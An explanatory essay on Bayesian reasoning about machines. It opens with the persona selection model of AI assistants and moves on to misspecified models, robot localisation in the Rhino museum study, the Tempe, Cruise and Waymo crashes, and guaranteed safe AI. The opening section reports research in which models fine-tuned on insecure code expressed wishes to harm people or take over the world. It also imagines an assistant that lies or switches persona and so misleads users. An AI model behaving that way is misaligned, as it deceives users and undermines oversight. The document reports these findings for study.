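*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a broad Bayesian description of the character of AI assistants, developing an idea that several earlier writers had proposed. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text by simulating many kinds of people and fictional characters. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an assistant. According to the paper, this further training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits explain most of what users see.

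In its strongest form, the idea treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is:

P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(response | prompt, character).

The following made-up numbers show what happens if developers train a model to write code with security flaws that nobody requested.

| Character | Before | Probability of writing flawed code | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
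| Careless helper | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Malicious helper | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

The probability of a malicious character rises from 1% to 31%, so the model should also behave worse in conversations that have nothing to do with code. But if the training prompts explicitly ask for flawed code, all three characters would write it, so the example would not be evidence for any of them.

Marks and colleagues cite experiments that found both effects. Models trained to write insecure code expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world, but not when the training prompts had asked for insecure code. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

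Studies of internal activity provide further support. In versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned, researchers found a pattern of activity that also occurs when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the misbehaviour more common, and weakening it made the misbehaviour less common. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes can identify emotional content equally well in models before and after assistant training, so that training does not create the ability. In its *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, Anthropic adds that it would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

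The main weakness of the description is that nobody has listed the possible characters or measured their priors and likelihoods. It predicts the direction of a change but not its size. Rescorla raised the same objection to Bayesian accounts of pea roots. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a quantitative pattern. When researchers trained whole models to show an unsafe character, the rate of unsafe behaviour in situations like those in training often predicted the rate in other situations, and the relationship was a straight line on a suitable scale. But the line was steeper when they changed only the early layers than when they changed only later ones. Bayes' theorem has no term for which layers change, so the evidence in the training examples alone can't account for this difference.

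The equation also doesn't imply that a network has one part that chooses a character and another that acts it out. *R²A* (2026) uses a similar equation and states that choosing and acting need not be separate modules.

Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat all further training as evidence. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises to assign one of two tasks by tossing a coin. Heads meant a probability puzzle that the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before assistant training, the model gave heads and tails about equal chances in most variants of this test. A model that only predicted what users write should also have given them about equal chances, so the Assistant's preferences had affected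 the user's message.

Some behaviour doesn't fit any plausible character. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect, and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network failed to simulate a consistent character. That may be right, but the persona selection model would be hard to refute if its defenders could explain every strange answer this way.

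Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the character explains everything an assistant does. One view is that the network only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters. The opposite view is that the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. A possibility between these is that training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. For example, a model trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics could learn to play a character that lies, or it could switch, for that topic alone, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case no character would be lying, but users would still be misled, and someone who had studied only the usual character would not expect it.

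## What happens when the model's assumptions are false

A machine can carry out Bayesian inference exactly and still be badly wrong about the world, because Bayes' theorem takes the hypotheses and the likelihoods as given. Enough evidence will usually raise the probability of a true hypothesis that started with a low prior, but more evidence can't fix a model in which no hypothesis matches how the world works. Statisticians call this problem misspecification, and every robot's model has it to some degree.

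Thrun and colleagues list four things that violate the complete-state assumption behind the Bayes filter:

- The surroundings change in ways that the state leaves out, as when people walk in front of the sensors.
- The probabilities in the model are inaccurate, for example because of an error in the map.
- The program approximates the belief with a grid or a bell curve, and the resulting errors carry over into later steps.
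- The control software has variables of its own. A stored destination, for instance, influences a whole series of movement commands, so earlier commands help to predict later ones even when the pose is known.

*Probabilistic Robotics* reports that Bayes filters are "surprisingly robust" in practice to violations of the Markov assumption, and advises designers to choose the state so that whatever they leave out has an almost random effect. Random errors tend to cancel out over many readings, but errors in the same direction add up.

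### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a sensor reading is four times as likely if a door is open as if it is closed. One such reading takes even odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8 that the door is open. Five independent readings multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024 and give a probability of 0.999. But if the same patch of glare affects all five, the last four add no information and the probability should stay at 0.8, though a filter that assumes independence still calculates 0.999.

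The mistake can reverse a decision. In the earlier door example, getting through has a utility of 1 and hitting a closed door has a utility of −100. If the robot believes the door is open with probability 0.999, its expected utility for driving ahead is about 0.9. At the correct probability of 0.8, the expected utility is −19.2.

Laser scanners make this a routine problem, because one scan can contain hundreds of beams and neighbouring beams often hit the same object. Suppose each of 180 beams favours one pose over another by only 10%. Multiplying the likelihoods gives odds of about 28 million to one from a single scan. Thrun and colleagues suggest using only a few evenly spaced beams, such as eight, which would give odds of about 2 to 1. Another remedy is to weaken every likelihood by raising it to a power α below 1:

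P(z | x)ᵅ.

With α = 0.2, the five readings affected by glare count as one and the probability is 0.8 again. But if the readings were independent, the same exponent would discard four fifths of the evidence. The right value depends on how strongly the errors are linked, so programmers usually have to find it by testing values on recorded data.

### Robots in a crowded museum

Fox and colleagues measured how much damage a false assumption of independence does, using recordings from the tour-guide robot Rhino in the Deutsches Museum in Bonn. They made one recording over 2 hours and about 1,000 metres, while the museum was closed and Rhino was guiding only internet visitors. They made the other over 4.8 hours and about 1,540 metres at peak visiting times, when people blocked more than half of the laser readings for long stretches.

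The program's sensor model allowed for an occasional person in front of a beam, but it treated each blocked beam as independent of the others. A crowd blocks many beams at once and keeps blocking them. Thrun and colleagues describe visitors who happen to line up like a wall. Each reading makes the robot slightly more confident that it is next to a real wall, until it is almost certain.

Fox and colleagues compared the plain Bayes filter with two versions that discard suspect readings. The *entropy filter* is the one that keeps only readings that confirm the current belief, which it judges by whether they lower the belief's entropy. The *distance filter* is the one that discards readings that a visitor has probably shortened. For each reading d, it computes the probability that the map predicts a longer distance, averaged over the robot's current belief:

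P(d is too short) = Σ bel(x) × P(expected distance > d | x).

It discards the reading if this probability is above 0.99, so a reading that is much longer than expected always stays in.

The researchers also tested recovery by making 20 altered versions of each recording. At random moments, they turned the robot by about 180 degrees and shifted it by up to a metre, without giving the programs any data about the change. The table shows the percentage of time for which each program was lost. For the unaltered recordings, a program counted as lost when its error stayed above 45 centimetres for at least 20 seconds.

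| Program | Closed museum | Crowded museum | Closed, with displacements | Crowded, with displacements | Average recovery time in the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayes filter | 1.6% | 26.8% | 10.2% | 39.5% | 269 s |
| Entropy filter | 0.9% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 72.8% | 1,310 s |
| Distance filter | 0.0% | 1.2% | 6.8% | 7.8% | 235 s |

In ordinary operation the two filters did equally well in the crowd, and only the displacements revealed the entropy filter's weakness. Suppose a robot gives a probability of 0.99 to place A and 0.01 to place B, but is actually at B. A reading that is four times as likely at B as at A would lower the probability of A to 0.96. The entropy filter rejects this reading because it would make the robot less certain. Four such readings would make B the more probable place, but the filter rejects each one, so the probability of A stays at 0.99.

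The distance filter lets the robot recover because it still accepts many readings that contradict the belief, but recovery took almost four minutes on average. At Rhino's average speed in the crowded recording, including stops, the robot would travel about 21 metres in that time while mistaken about where it was.

One weakness of the experiment is that the true path was itself an estimate, which Fox and colleagues made by averaging the results of repeated runs of the programs and checking the path by eye. Differences as small as 1.1% against 1.2% are therefore meaningless, but error in the estimate can hardly explain a gap of 25 percentage points.

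The robots' record with the public is less informative. Rhino used the entropy filter and travelled more than 18 kilometres in six days. Its software caused one collision, with an obstacle its sensors couldn't detect, when the position error slightly exceeded a safety margin of 30 centimetres. The museums contained many such obstacles, including glass cases, metal bars and staircases, and the robots had to use the map to avoid them. Fox and colleagues developed the distance filter after analysing the collision, and report that it operated reliably when Minerva used it in Washington for 13 days and 44 kilometres. But a robot that averaged one such collision every 18 kilometres would still have about a 9% chance of covering 44 kilometres without any. Fox and colleagues call the evidence from the deployments anecdotal.

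### The roboticists' reply

Roboticists have long known that their models are false. Thrun and colleagues argue that probabilistic programs need less accurate models than classical planners and less accurate sensors than behaviour-based robots. Fox and colleagues' results partly support this claim. The plain filter lost track of the robot's position only 1.6% of the time in the closed museum, and with the distance filter a robot could track its position in an office building using a map that showed the walls but no furniture.

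This seems right as a comparison between methods, but it doesn't show that a given model is accurate enough for a given building. The plain filter's performance in the crowd shows how quickly a model can become too inaccurate.

Much of the robustness also comes from departures from the exact calculation. Besides discarding readings and weakening likelihoods, programmers sometimes model a sensor as noisier than it is. Thrun and colleagues explain that an ordinary particle filter fails if its sensor is perfect, because no randomly placed particle will be at exactly the right pose, and that assuming some noise solves the problem. They recommend collecting reference data and adjusting the program until it works well. This is good engineering, but the probabilities a robot reports after such tuning are no longer the posterior of the model its designers wrote down, so someone has to measure how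 often the robot is right when it reports 0.99.

### What a posterior converges to

A robot's pose keeps changing, so old readings soon stop being useful. When a machine learns about something fixed, such as the reliability of a lift, evidence accumulates. This raises the question of where the posterior ends up if every hypothesis is false.

It usually settles on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If P*(x) is the true probability of observation x and P(x | θ) is its probability under hypothesis θ, the divergence is

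D(θ) = Σ P*(x) × log [ P*(x) / P(x | θ) ].

This is the same kind of sum that measured a network's avoidable loss in the derivation of the posterior predictive. With n independent observations, the log odds of hypothesis A over hypothesis B change on average by

n × [ D(B) − D(A) ].

The closer hypothesis therefore gains on the other at a steady rate in log odds, however poor both of them are.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate this with a model that allows a coin only two possible chances of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the real chance is 0.6. The divergence is 0.15 bits for the 0.8 hypothesis and 0.55 bits for the 0.2 hypothesis, so each toss adds an average of 0.4 bits in favour of 0.8. After 50 tosses, the odds for 0.8 are typically about a million to one. The program is then almost certain of a false hypothesis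 and predicts 80% heads, although the coin lands heads 60% of the time.

If the real coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally wrong and the posterior should stay close to even odds, but it doesn't. Each extra head multiplies the odds by four and each extra tail divides them by four, so the odds depend only on the difference between the two counts. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, there is a 37% chance that this difference is 10 or more. The program will then give odds of at least a million to one for whichever hypothesis the tosses happened to favor.

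This problem disappears if the model includes every chance of heads from 0.2 to 0.8. For richer models, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves convergence to the closest hypothesis under two main conditions. The prior must give enough probability to hypotheses near the closest one, and the model must not be too complex, by a measure adapted to false models. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by example that the usual condition on the prior isn't sufficient by itself.

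### When the posterior misses even the closest hypothesis

Grünwald and van Ommen found that the posterior can go wrong in an ordinary-looking problem, fitting a curve to data. In their simplest version, each point is generated by flipping a fair coin. If it lands heads, the input x is a random number between −1 and 1, and the output y is random noise around zero. If it lands tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The program chooses among polynomials of degree up to 50 and falsely assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, when half of the points have no noise at all. The closest hypothesis is still the flat line y = 0, which has a substantial prior.

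With 100 points, the posterior favoured complicated curves and predicted badly. When the program learned only from the noisy points, it did very well, so the points that lay exactly on the correct line caused the problem.

This happens because a Bayesian program predicts with a weighted mixture of curves. Many different curves can agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so the mixture's predictions are narrow at zero and spread out everywhere else. This matches the real pattern of noise, which no single curve in the model can do. The mixture therefore predicts well as measured by log loss, and the posterior gives more weight to the complicated curves that make this possible. But when the program must give a single number for y, the average of those curves is a poor guess.

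In larger experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen gave the program up to 50 or up to 100 input variables, of which only four mattered. The extra variables did harm only when the noise assumption was false. The program then made large errors, underestimated them, and needed much more data to recover with 100 variables than with 50. They suspect that it would never recover with an unlimited number of variables. They say they chose the example to cause trouble, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. Still, the result undermines the common advice to guard against a false model by adding more hypotheses.

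### Close to the truth, but bad for the task

Even when the posterior concentrates on the closest hypothesis, that hypothesis may be a bad one to act on. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts everything the machine observes, including observations that don't matter to the task. In this made-up example, a delivery robot has two hypotheses about a shortcut.

| Outcome of a trip | True probability | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
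|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.70 |
| Late | 0.49 | 0.499 | 0.29 |
| Fall | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Hypothesis B has the right risk of a fall, while A makes it ten times too low. But A predicts delays much better, and delays happen all the time, so its divergence is smaller. After 100 trips with typical results, including one fall, the odds favor A by about 1,750 to 1. If a trip earns 4 points and a fall loses 1,000, a robot that believes A expects to gain 3 points per trip but loses 6 on average. A robot that believed B would avoid the short cut.

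In some tasks the closest hypothesis works well. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a program wrongly assuming bell-shaped errors can still learn the correct average relationship between two quantities. However, *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows that a misspecified posterior can give uncertainty ranges that are too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution.

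Suppose a robot averages 100 readings from a sensor and assumes an error variance of 1. If the true variance is 4, the range it reports as 95% certain contains the right answer only 67% of the time. If the true variance is 0.25, the range is twice as wide as it needs to be. More readings narrow the range but don't change how often it contains the right answer.

### Noticing that something is wrong

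A filter predicts each reading before it arrives, so a program can check the prediction against the actual reading. In the earlier Kalman filter example, the belief had a variance of 4 and the sensor a variance of 1, so the gap between the predicted and actual readings should have a variance of 5. Dividing each squared gap by its predicted variance gives a number that should average 1. If the model is right, the average over 20 steps will exceed 1.57 only about 5% of the time. The gaps should also be unrelated from one step to the next, so a run of errors in the same direction suggests that the readings share a cause.

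Such a check can't detect a false belief that predicts the same readings as the true one. If a robot is mistaken about which of three identical doors it is at, its readings will match its predictions until it moves. When the check does raise an alarm, it doesn't show which assumption has failed.

Thrun and colleagues use a similar check to decide when a particle filter should consider new positions. The program keeps a short-term and a long-term average of how likely the readings were. When it draws a new set of particles, it replaces each one by a random pose with probability

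max(0, 1 − short-term average / long-term average).

If recent readings are only 40% as likely as usual, about 60% of the new particles are random. In one demonstration, a referee picked up a legged soccer robot and moved it. The first landmark the robot saw from its new position changed nothing, because the short-term average of the readings' likelihood was still high. After several more, the program added many random particles and the robot found its position.

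These particles act as reserve hypotheses, which are also useful outside localisation. Suppose the program with the 0.2 and 0.8 coins also gives a prior of 0.01 to the hypothesis that the chance of heads could be anything between 0 and 1. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the probability of this reserve hypothesis rises to 0.99. But a reserve hypothesis also needs a likelihood, and the one used here still assumes that the tosses are independent. If a faulty sensor reported every toss five times, the program would count the copies as new evidence under all three hypotheses. Similarly, random poses help a robot that has lost its place only if its map is correct.

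### Learning more slowly from the evidence

The exponent that Thrun and colleagues apply to laser beams has a general form in statistics, the *tempered posterior*:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodᵅ.

With α = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and with α = 0 the program learns nothing. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tries a range of values for α and keeps the one that would have best predicted each data point from the earlier points. It scores every hypothesis separately and then averages the scores, so a mixture of bad curves scores badly even if the mixture as a whole predicts well. In the experiments with false noise assumptions, SafeBayes did far better than ordinary Bayesian inference. When the assumptions were true, it was usually only slightly worse.

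Tempering has less effect once there is plenty of data. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the posterior concentrates around one best hypothesis, the choice of the exponent α soon makes almost no difference to the predictions. In the example with the 0.6 coin, an exponent of 0.2 reduces the average gain from 0.4 bits per toss to 0.08, so the odds in favour of 0.8 take 250 tosses to reach a million to one instead of 50. McLatchie and colleagues conclude that tempering can't correct the poor calibration caused by a false model. Their result is consistent with the success of SafeBayes, which helped most where the ordinary posterior was slow to concentrate.

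Choosing the exponent is also difficult. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) compared five methods on a regression that left out a relevant variable. As the data grew, the exponents from SafeBayes approached a constant, while those from a Bayesian form of cross-validation, which tests predictions on data points held back from the calculation, shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n. With an exponent of 1/n, n data points count for as much as one, so adding data does not increase the total weight of the evidence.

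Tempering therefore seems better suited to tracking a robot's pose than to learning a fixed quantity. The robot relies mostly on recent readings, so its sample is always small enough for the exponent to matter. But a program that estimates how often a staircase causes falls will eventually reach the same wrong answer with or without tempering.

### Margins that don't depend on the model

*Conformal prediction*, a method that Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s onwards, leaves the model as it is and measures its errors. Suppose engineers record a robot's position error on 99 trips, sort the errors by size, and find that the 90th smallest is 40 centimetres. If the next trip is like the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it will be no more than 40 centimetres. For n recorded trips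 and an allowed failure rate ε, the margin is the error in place

(n + 1) × (1 − ε),

rounded up. The guarantee holds however false the robot's model is. A worse model only produces a wider margin.

However, the guarantee is an average over trips. If 80% of trips are in quiet corridors and 20% in crowds, the margin could hold on 99% of the quiet trips and only 54% of the crowded ones, and still reach 90% overall. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for each condition if they recorded which trips were crowded.

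Conformal prediction does not need a correct likelihood, but it still requires that new trips resemble the recorded ones, or more exactly that the order of the trips makes no difference. If engineers had calibrated Rhino's plain filter in the closed museum, they would have measured a program that was lost 1.6% of the time. On the first busy day, it would have been lost 26.8% of the time, and the margin would have been worthless.

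Learned robot policies depend on the same assumption, and they usually have no explicit likelihood that a program could check for errors. Engineers can instead monitor how unfamiliar a scene is, as Keller and colleagues did in 2026. But one version of their score failed to detect the error in the arm's reported position, so an engineer relying on it would have kept trusting a margin calibrated before the error appeared.

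## From a safe model to a safe machine

People who call a robot safe because of its Bayesian model are relying on an argument with five premises, even if they never write it down:

1. In the model, the agent's behaviour is safe.
2. The machine implements the model.
3. The world is among the model's hypotheses.
4. Approximation errors stay within a known bound.
5. All this remains true as the machine learns and people adapt to it.

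If every premise is true and the bound is small enough, the machine is safe. But doubts about the premises add up. If each of five premises has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false may be as high as 25%. If one is false, the machine might still be safe, but the model would no longer be a good reason to think so.

### What would establish each premise

Engineers can prove that behaviour is safe in the model, or calculate the probability of harm and compare it with a limit. Proving that a policy is Bayes-optimal doesn't prove that it is safe. In the tiger game the best policy still opens the tiger's door about 3% of the time, and the delivery robot that follows its table has an accident on 6% of trips even if its model is perfect. A safety proof may also leave out a harm. If the model penalises falling down the stairs but not blocking a fire exit, engineers can't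 use it to show that the robot will keep the exit clear.

Engineers can establish that the machine implements the model by reading the code, or by changing the stored prior and checking that the behaviour changes as the model predicts. For trained networks, they need experiments on internal activity, like the ones that shifted a small transformer's belief state. A machine does not implement the model if part of its program follows a different rule. For example, a QMDP robot stores a correct belief but plans as if all its uncertainty were about to vanish.

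Every proof about the model starts from its hypotheses, so no such proof can show that one of them describes the world correctly. Strictly speaking, none of them does for any real robot. Engineers need a weaker assumption, that what the model leaves out seldom affects safety, and they have to support it with observations of the robot's real surroundings. This assumption failed in the crowded museum, where Rhino's plain filter lost track of the robot's position more than a quarter of the time.

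A bound on approximation errors can come from a mathematical guarantee, or from comparing the program's results with exact answers on small problems. The bound needs to be tight enough for the decision at hand. In the earlier door example, the robot should drive ahead only if its belief that the door is open is above 100/101, or about 0.990. The correct belief is 0.983, so it should wait, but an overestimate of one percentage point would send it forward.

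Engineers have to check the last premise repeatedly, after every software update and periodically between updates. For example, children who learn that the delivery robot always stops for them may start jumping in front of it. If they do, earlier accident records will understate the risk.

### Errors that the tests share

If a team uses one model to design a robot, generate its simulated tests and describe the results, a mistake in the model may not show up in either the tests or the descriptions. Suppose the delivery robot's simulator makes the same assumption about the camera as the model does. The robot then has an accident on 6% of simulated trips, as the model predicts. In the badly lit building, however, the camera misses half of the slippery floors, and the actual rate is 11%. When the robot sees no shine there, its log gives the floor a 0.2 probability of being slippery, although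 the correct figure is 0.38.

Bayes' theorem explains why more tests of this sort don't help. Suppose the engineers give a probability of 0.1 to a serious error in the design, and each independent test would expose such an error 20% of the time. Twenty passes in a row multiply the odds of an error by 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01, so its probability falls to about 0.001. But if the simulator contains the same error, the robot is just as likely to pass with the error as without it, so the probability stays at 0.1 however many tests the robot passes.

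Shared errors also weaken the case for backup systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual calculation. If two components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² uses. With n = 1,000, that is once in a million. But if a tenth of the failures have a cause that makes both components fail, they fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often.

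Real recordings, outside testers and equipment from another manufacturer make the tests more independent, but the tests still miss events that everyone involved considers too unlikely to include.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at 44 mph. Its software then classified her as follows.

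| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
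| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its type. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

A Bayes filter would have kept the object's position and speed in the state alongside its type. Suppose four readings, taken half a second apart, place an object 0, 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1 metres from the kerb. The object is crossing at 1.4 metres per second, whether it is a bicycle or a person. A program that restarts tracking with each new classification may have only the latest position, which is not enough to calculate a speed.

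The software resembled a Bayes filter in that it combined data from lasers, radar and cameras and revised its predictions with each new detection. But the NTSB's timeline lists one classification at a time, whereas a Bayesian program would keep a probability for each, and Bayes' theorem gives no reason to discard an object's past positions because its type has become doubtful. Calling the software a Bayesian tracker would therefore have been wrong on the second premise, that the machine implements the model.

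The third premise, about the model's hypotheses, failed too. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crossing. It could still have predicted that the woman would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Pedestrians were not especially rare there. The city later counted 66 near the site in 24 hours, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

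Even when the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, its designed response was unsafe. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. After that second, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It was not programmed to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The test car hit the woman at 39 mph; braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment of detection would have reduced that to under 20 mph.

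Uber's design relied on a human operator to take over in an emergency. The software did not alert her when it began to hold back the brakes. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The safety of the design therefore depended on false assumptions about both the operator and people outside the car. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision.

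Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided hitting her in 17. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so the result, like any other claim about a model, depends on its assumptions.

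### The dragging in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then tried to pull to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from the reports of an investigation Cruise commissioned.

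The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. It accelerated towards her while she was crossing its lane, because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the robotaxi gained 8 mph while she was in its lane, which left it less time to react to anything unexpected. Later, its predicted paths for the woman and the other car were consistent with a collision, but the software's hypotheses did not include a collision between them until it happened.

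After another car hit a pedestrian, the robotaxi's software lost track of her and detected her only intermittently. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided the impact, but the robotaxi sent its first braking command about half a second later. It then misclassified the impact as a side collision and started to pull over a twentieth of a second after stopping. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the system essentially forgot her after the first collision, and when it began to move again it had forgotten that it had just run over someone.

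A Bayes filter would not have lost track of her so easily. Suppose its belief that a person is just in front of the bumper is 0.95, and the sensors miss a person there half the time because the car's bodywork blocks their view. One scan without a detection lowers the belief only to about 0.90. If the bodywork also blocks the next scans, they add no evidence and the belief should stay at about 0.90. With a 90% chance of a person in front of or under the car, no sensible utilities would favour driving on.

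As in Tempe, the investigators found no hardware or software failure. The robotaxi behaved as programmed, but its program tracked a probability distribution over the woman's position badly or not at all. Koopman calls on designers to look for such insufficiencies as well as faults. He also reports that Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical" and the idea of tracking the pedestrian through it "unrealistic". Engineers who consider an event unrealistic are likely to leave it out of the design and the tests.

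Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and told regulators that, with its new software, the robotaxi would have stayed still after the collision. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), which closed the US road safety regulator's investigation, records this claim. The claim may well be true, but it concerns an accident the engineers had already studied in detail. Cruise has since stopped operating, so nobody will find out how the new software would have handled other accidents.

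### A wrong answer about a school bus

Asking a person for help adds another source of evidence that may be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No". The National Transportation Safety Board found that the robotaxi then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

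A Bayesian program would combine such an answer with the evidence from its own sensors. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the car puts the probability that the signals are active at 0.95, and that assistants answer wrongly 2% of the time. A "No" divides the odds by 49, from 19 to 1 down to about 0.4 to 1. The probability is then 0.28, still far too high to drive past a bus that children may be leaving. A program that treats the answer as certain would set the probability to zero and drive past the bus.

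The case also bears on whether safety lasts through software changes. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its vehicles because they could pass stopped school buses after slowing or stopping, and it said it had already updated the software on all of them in November. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator is now reviewing that remedy because most of the incidents happened after the update. Austin's school district documented 19 incidents during the school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The regulator opened its review in November 2026 and has not yet determined the causes. Whatever the causes, Waymo's statement that it had updated the cars was poor evidence that they would now behave safely.

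### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to state the argument from model to machine explicitly and to check as much of it as possible by computer. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability of harm under that model. The AI can be a network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check what it does.

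"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At the bottom, developers have no world model, and their assumptions are hidden in the training data. The next level is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. At the top, the specification holds in every possible world, so the verifier needs no world model.

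Engineers can write an adequate model by hand for an aircraft controller, but they would probably have to learn one from data for a system that deals with people or the economy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a Bayesian approach that keeps a posterior over many possible models of the world. Computing this posterior exactly is infeasible, but some approximations converge to it as computation increases. This would help to bound the approximation error, though it would not ensure that any of the models under consideration is correct.

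The obvious objection is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. The simplest is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI is safe in the model for n steps, then the probability that the AI is safe in the real world is at least

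(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second for an hour, which is 36,000 steps. The guaranteed probability of safety is only about 3% if ε is one in 10,000, but 99.96% if ε is one in 100 million. The guarantee therefore depends on showing that ε is tiny. A proof inside the model can't show this, so somebody has to observe how often the real world departs from the model.

They also reply that an AI would need an accurate model of the world to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is somewhat persuasive for scenarios in which a highly capable AI escapes human control, but the AI's model could be in a form that no human can audit. The argument also doesn't cover machines that are dangerous because their models are poor, as the cars in Tempe and San Francisco were.

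The strongest reply seems to be that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. If Uber's assumptions had been written down, an auditor might have asked why the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crossings. This helps only if someone notices the gap, because a verifier using a world model without jaywalkers would have certified the software.

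People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. This would have covered the woman in Tempe, but it can make a machine very slow. Suppose a person standing 2 metres from a car's lane might walk into it at 1.5 metres per second, which gives the car 1.3 seconds to stop. Braking from 45 mph at 7 metres per second squared takes 2.9 seconds, so the car would have to slow to about 20 mph whenever someone stood that close to its lane. A less cautious model would let the car go faster, but safety would then depend on an assumption about what people won't do.

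Engineers already write safety specifications for tasks such as avoiding collisions, but nobody has a precise definition of harmful advice from a chatbot. One alternative is to require that the AI never give advice it believes is harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that checking this requires a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs. Even in the small Mess3 transformer, the most accurate probe found a direction that barely affected the model's predictions, so reading beliefs well enough for a proof seems far off.

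Dalrymple and colleagues also expected AI to make proofs much easier to find. That would help establish the premise about safety in the model and check that the code implements the model, but it would do little to show whether the model fits the world.

### Relying on tests alone

The main alternative is to test the machine's behaviour without modelling the world. Its great advantage is that real surroundings contain events no designer thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. With a uniform prior over failure rates, the probability that the rate is that low is 63%. Reaching 95% would take about three million miles without a failure.

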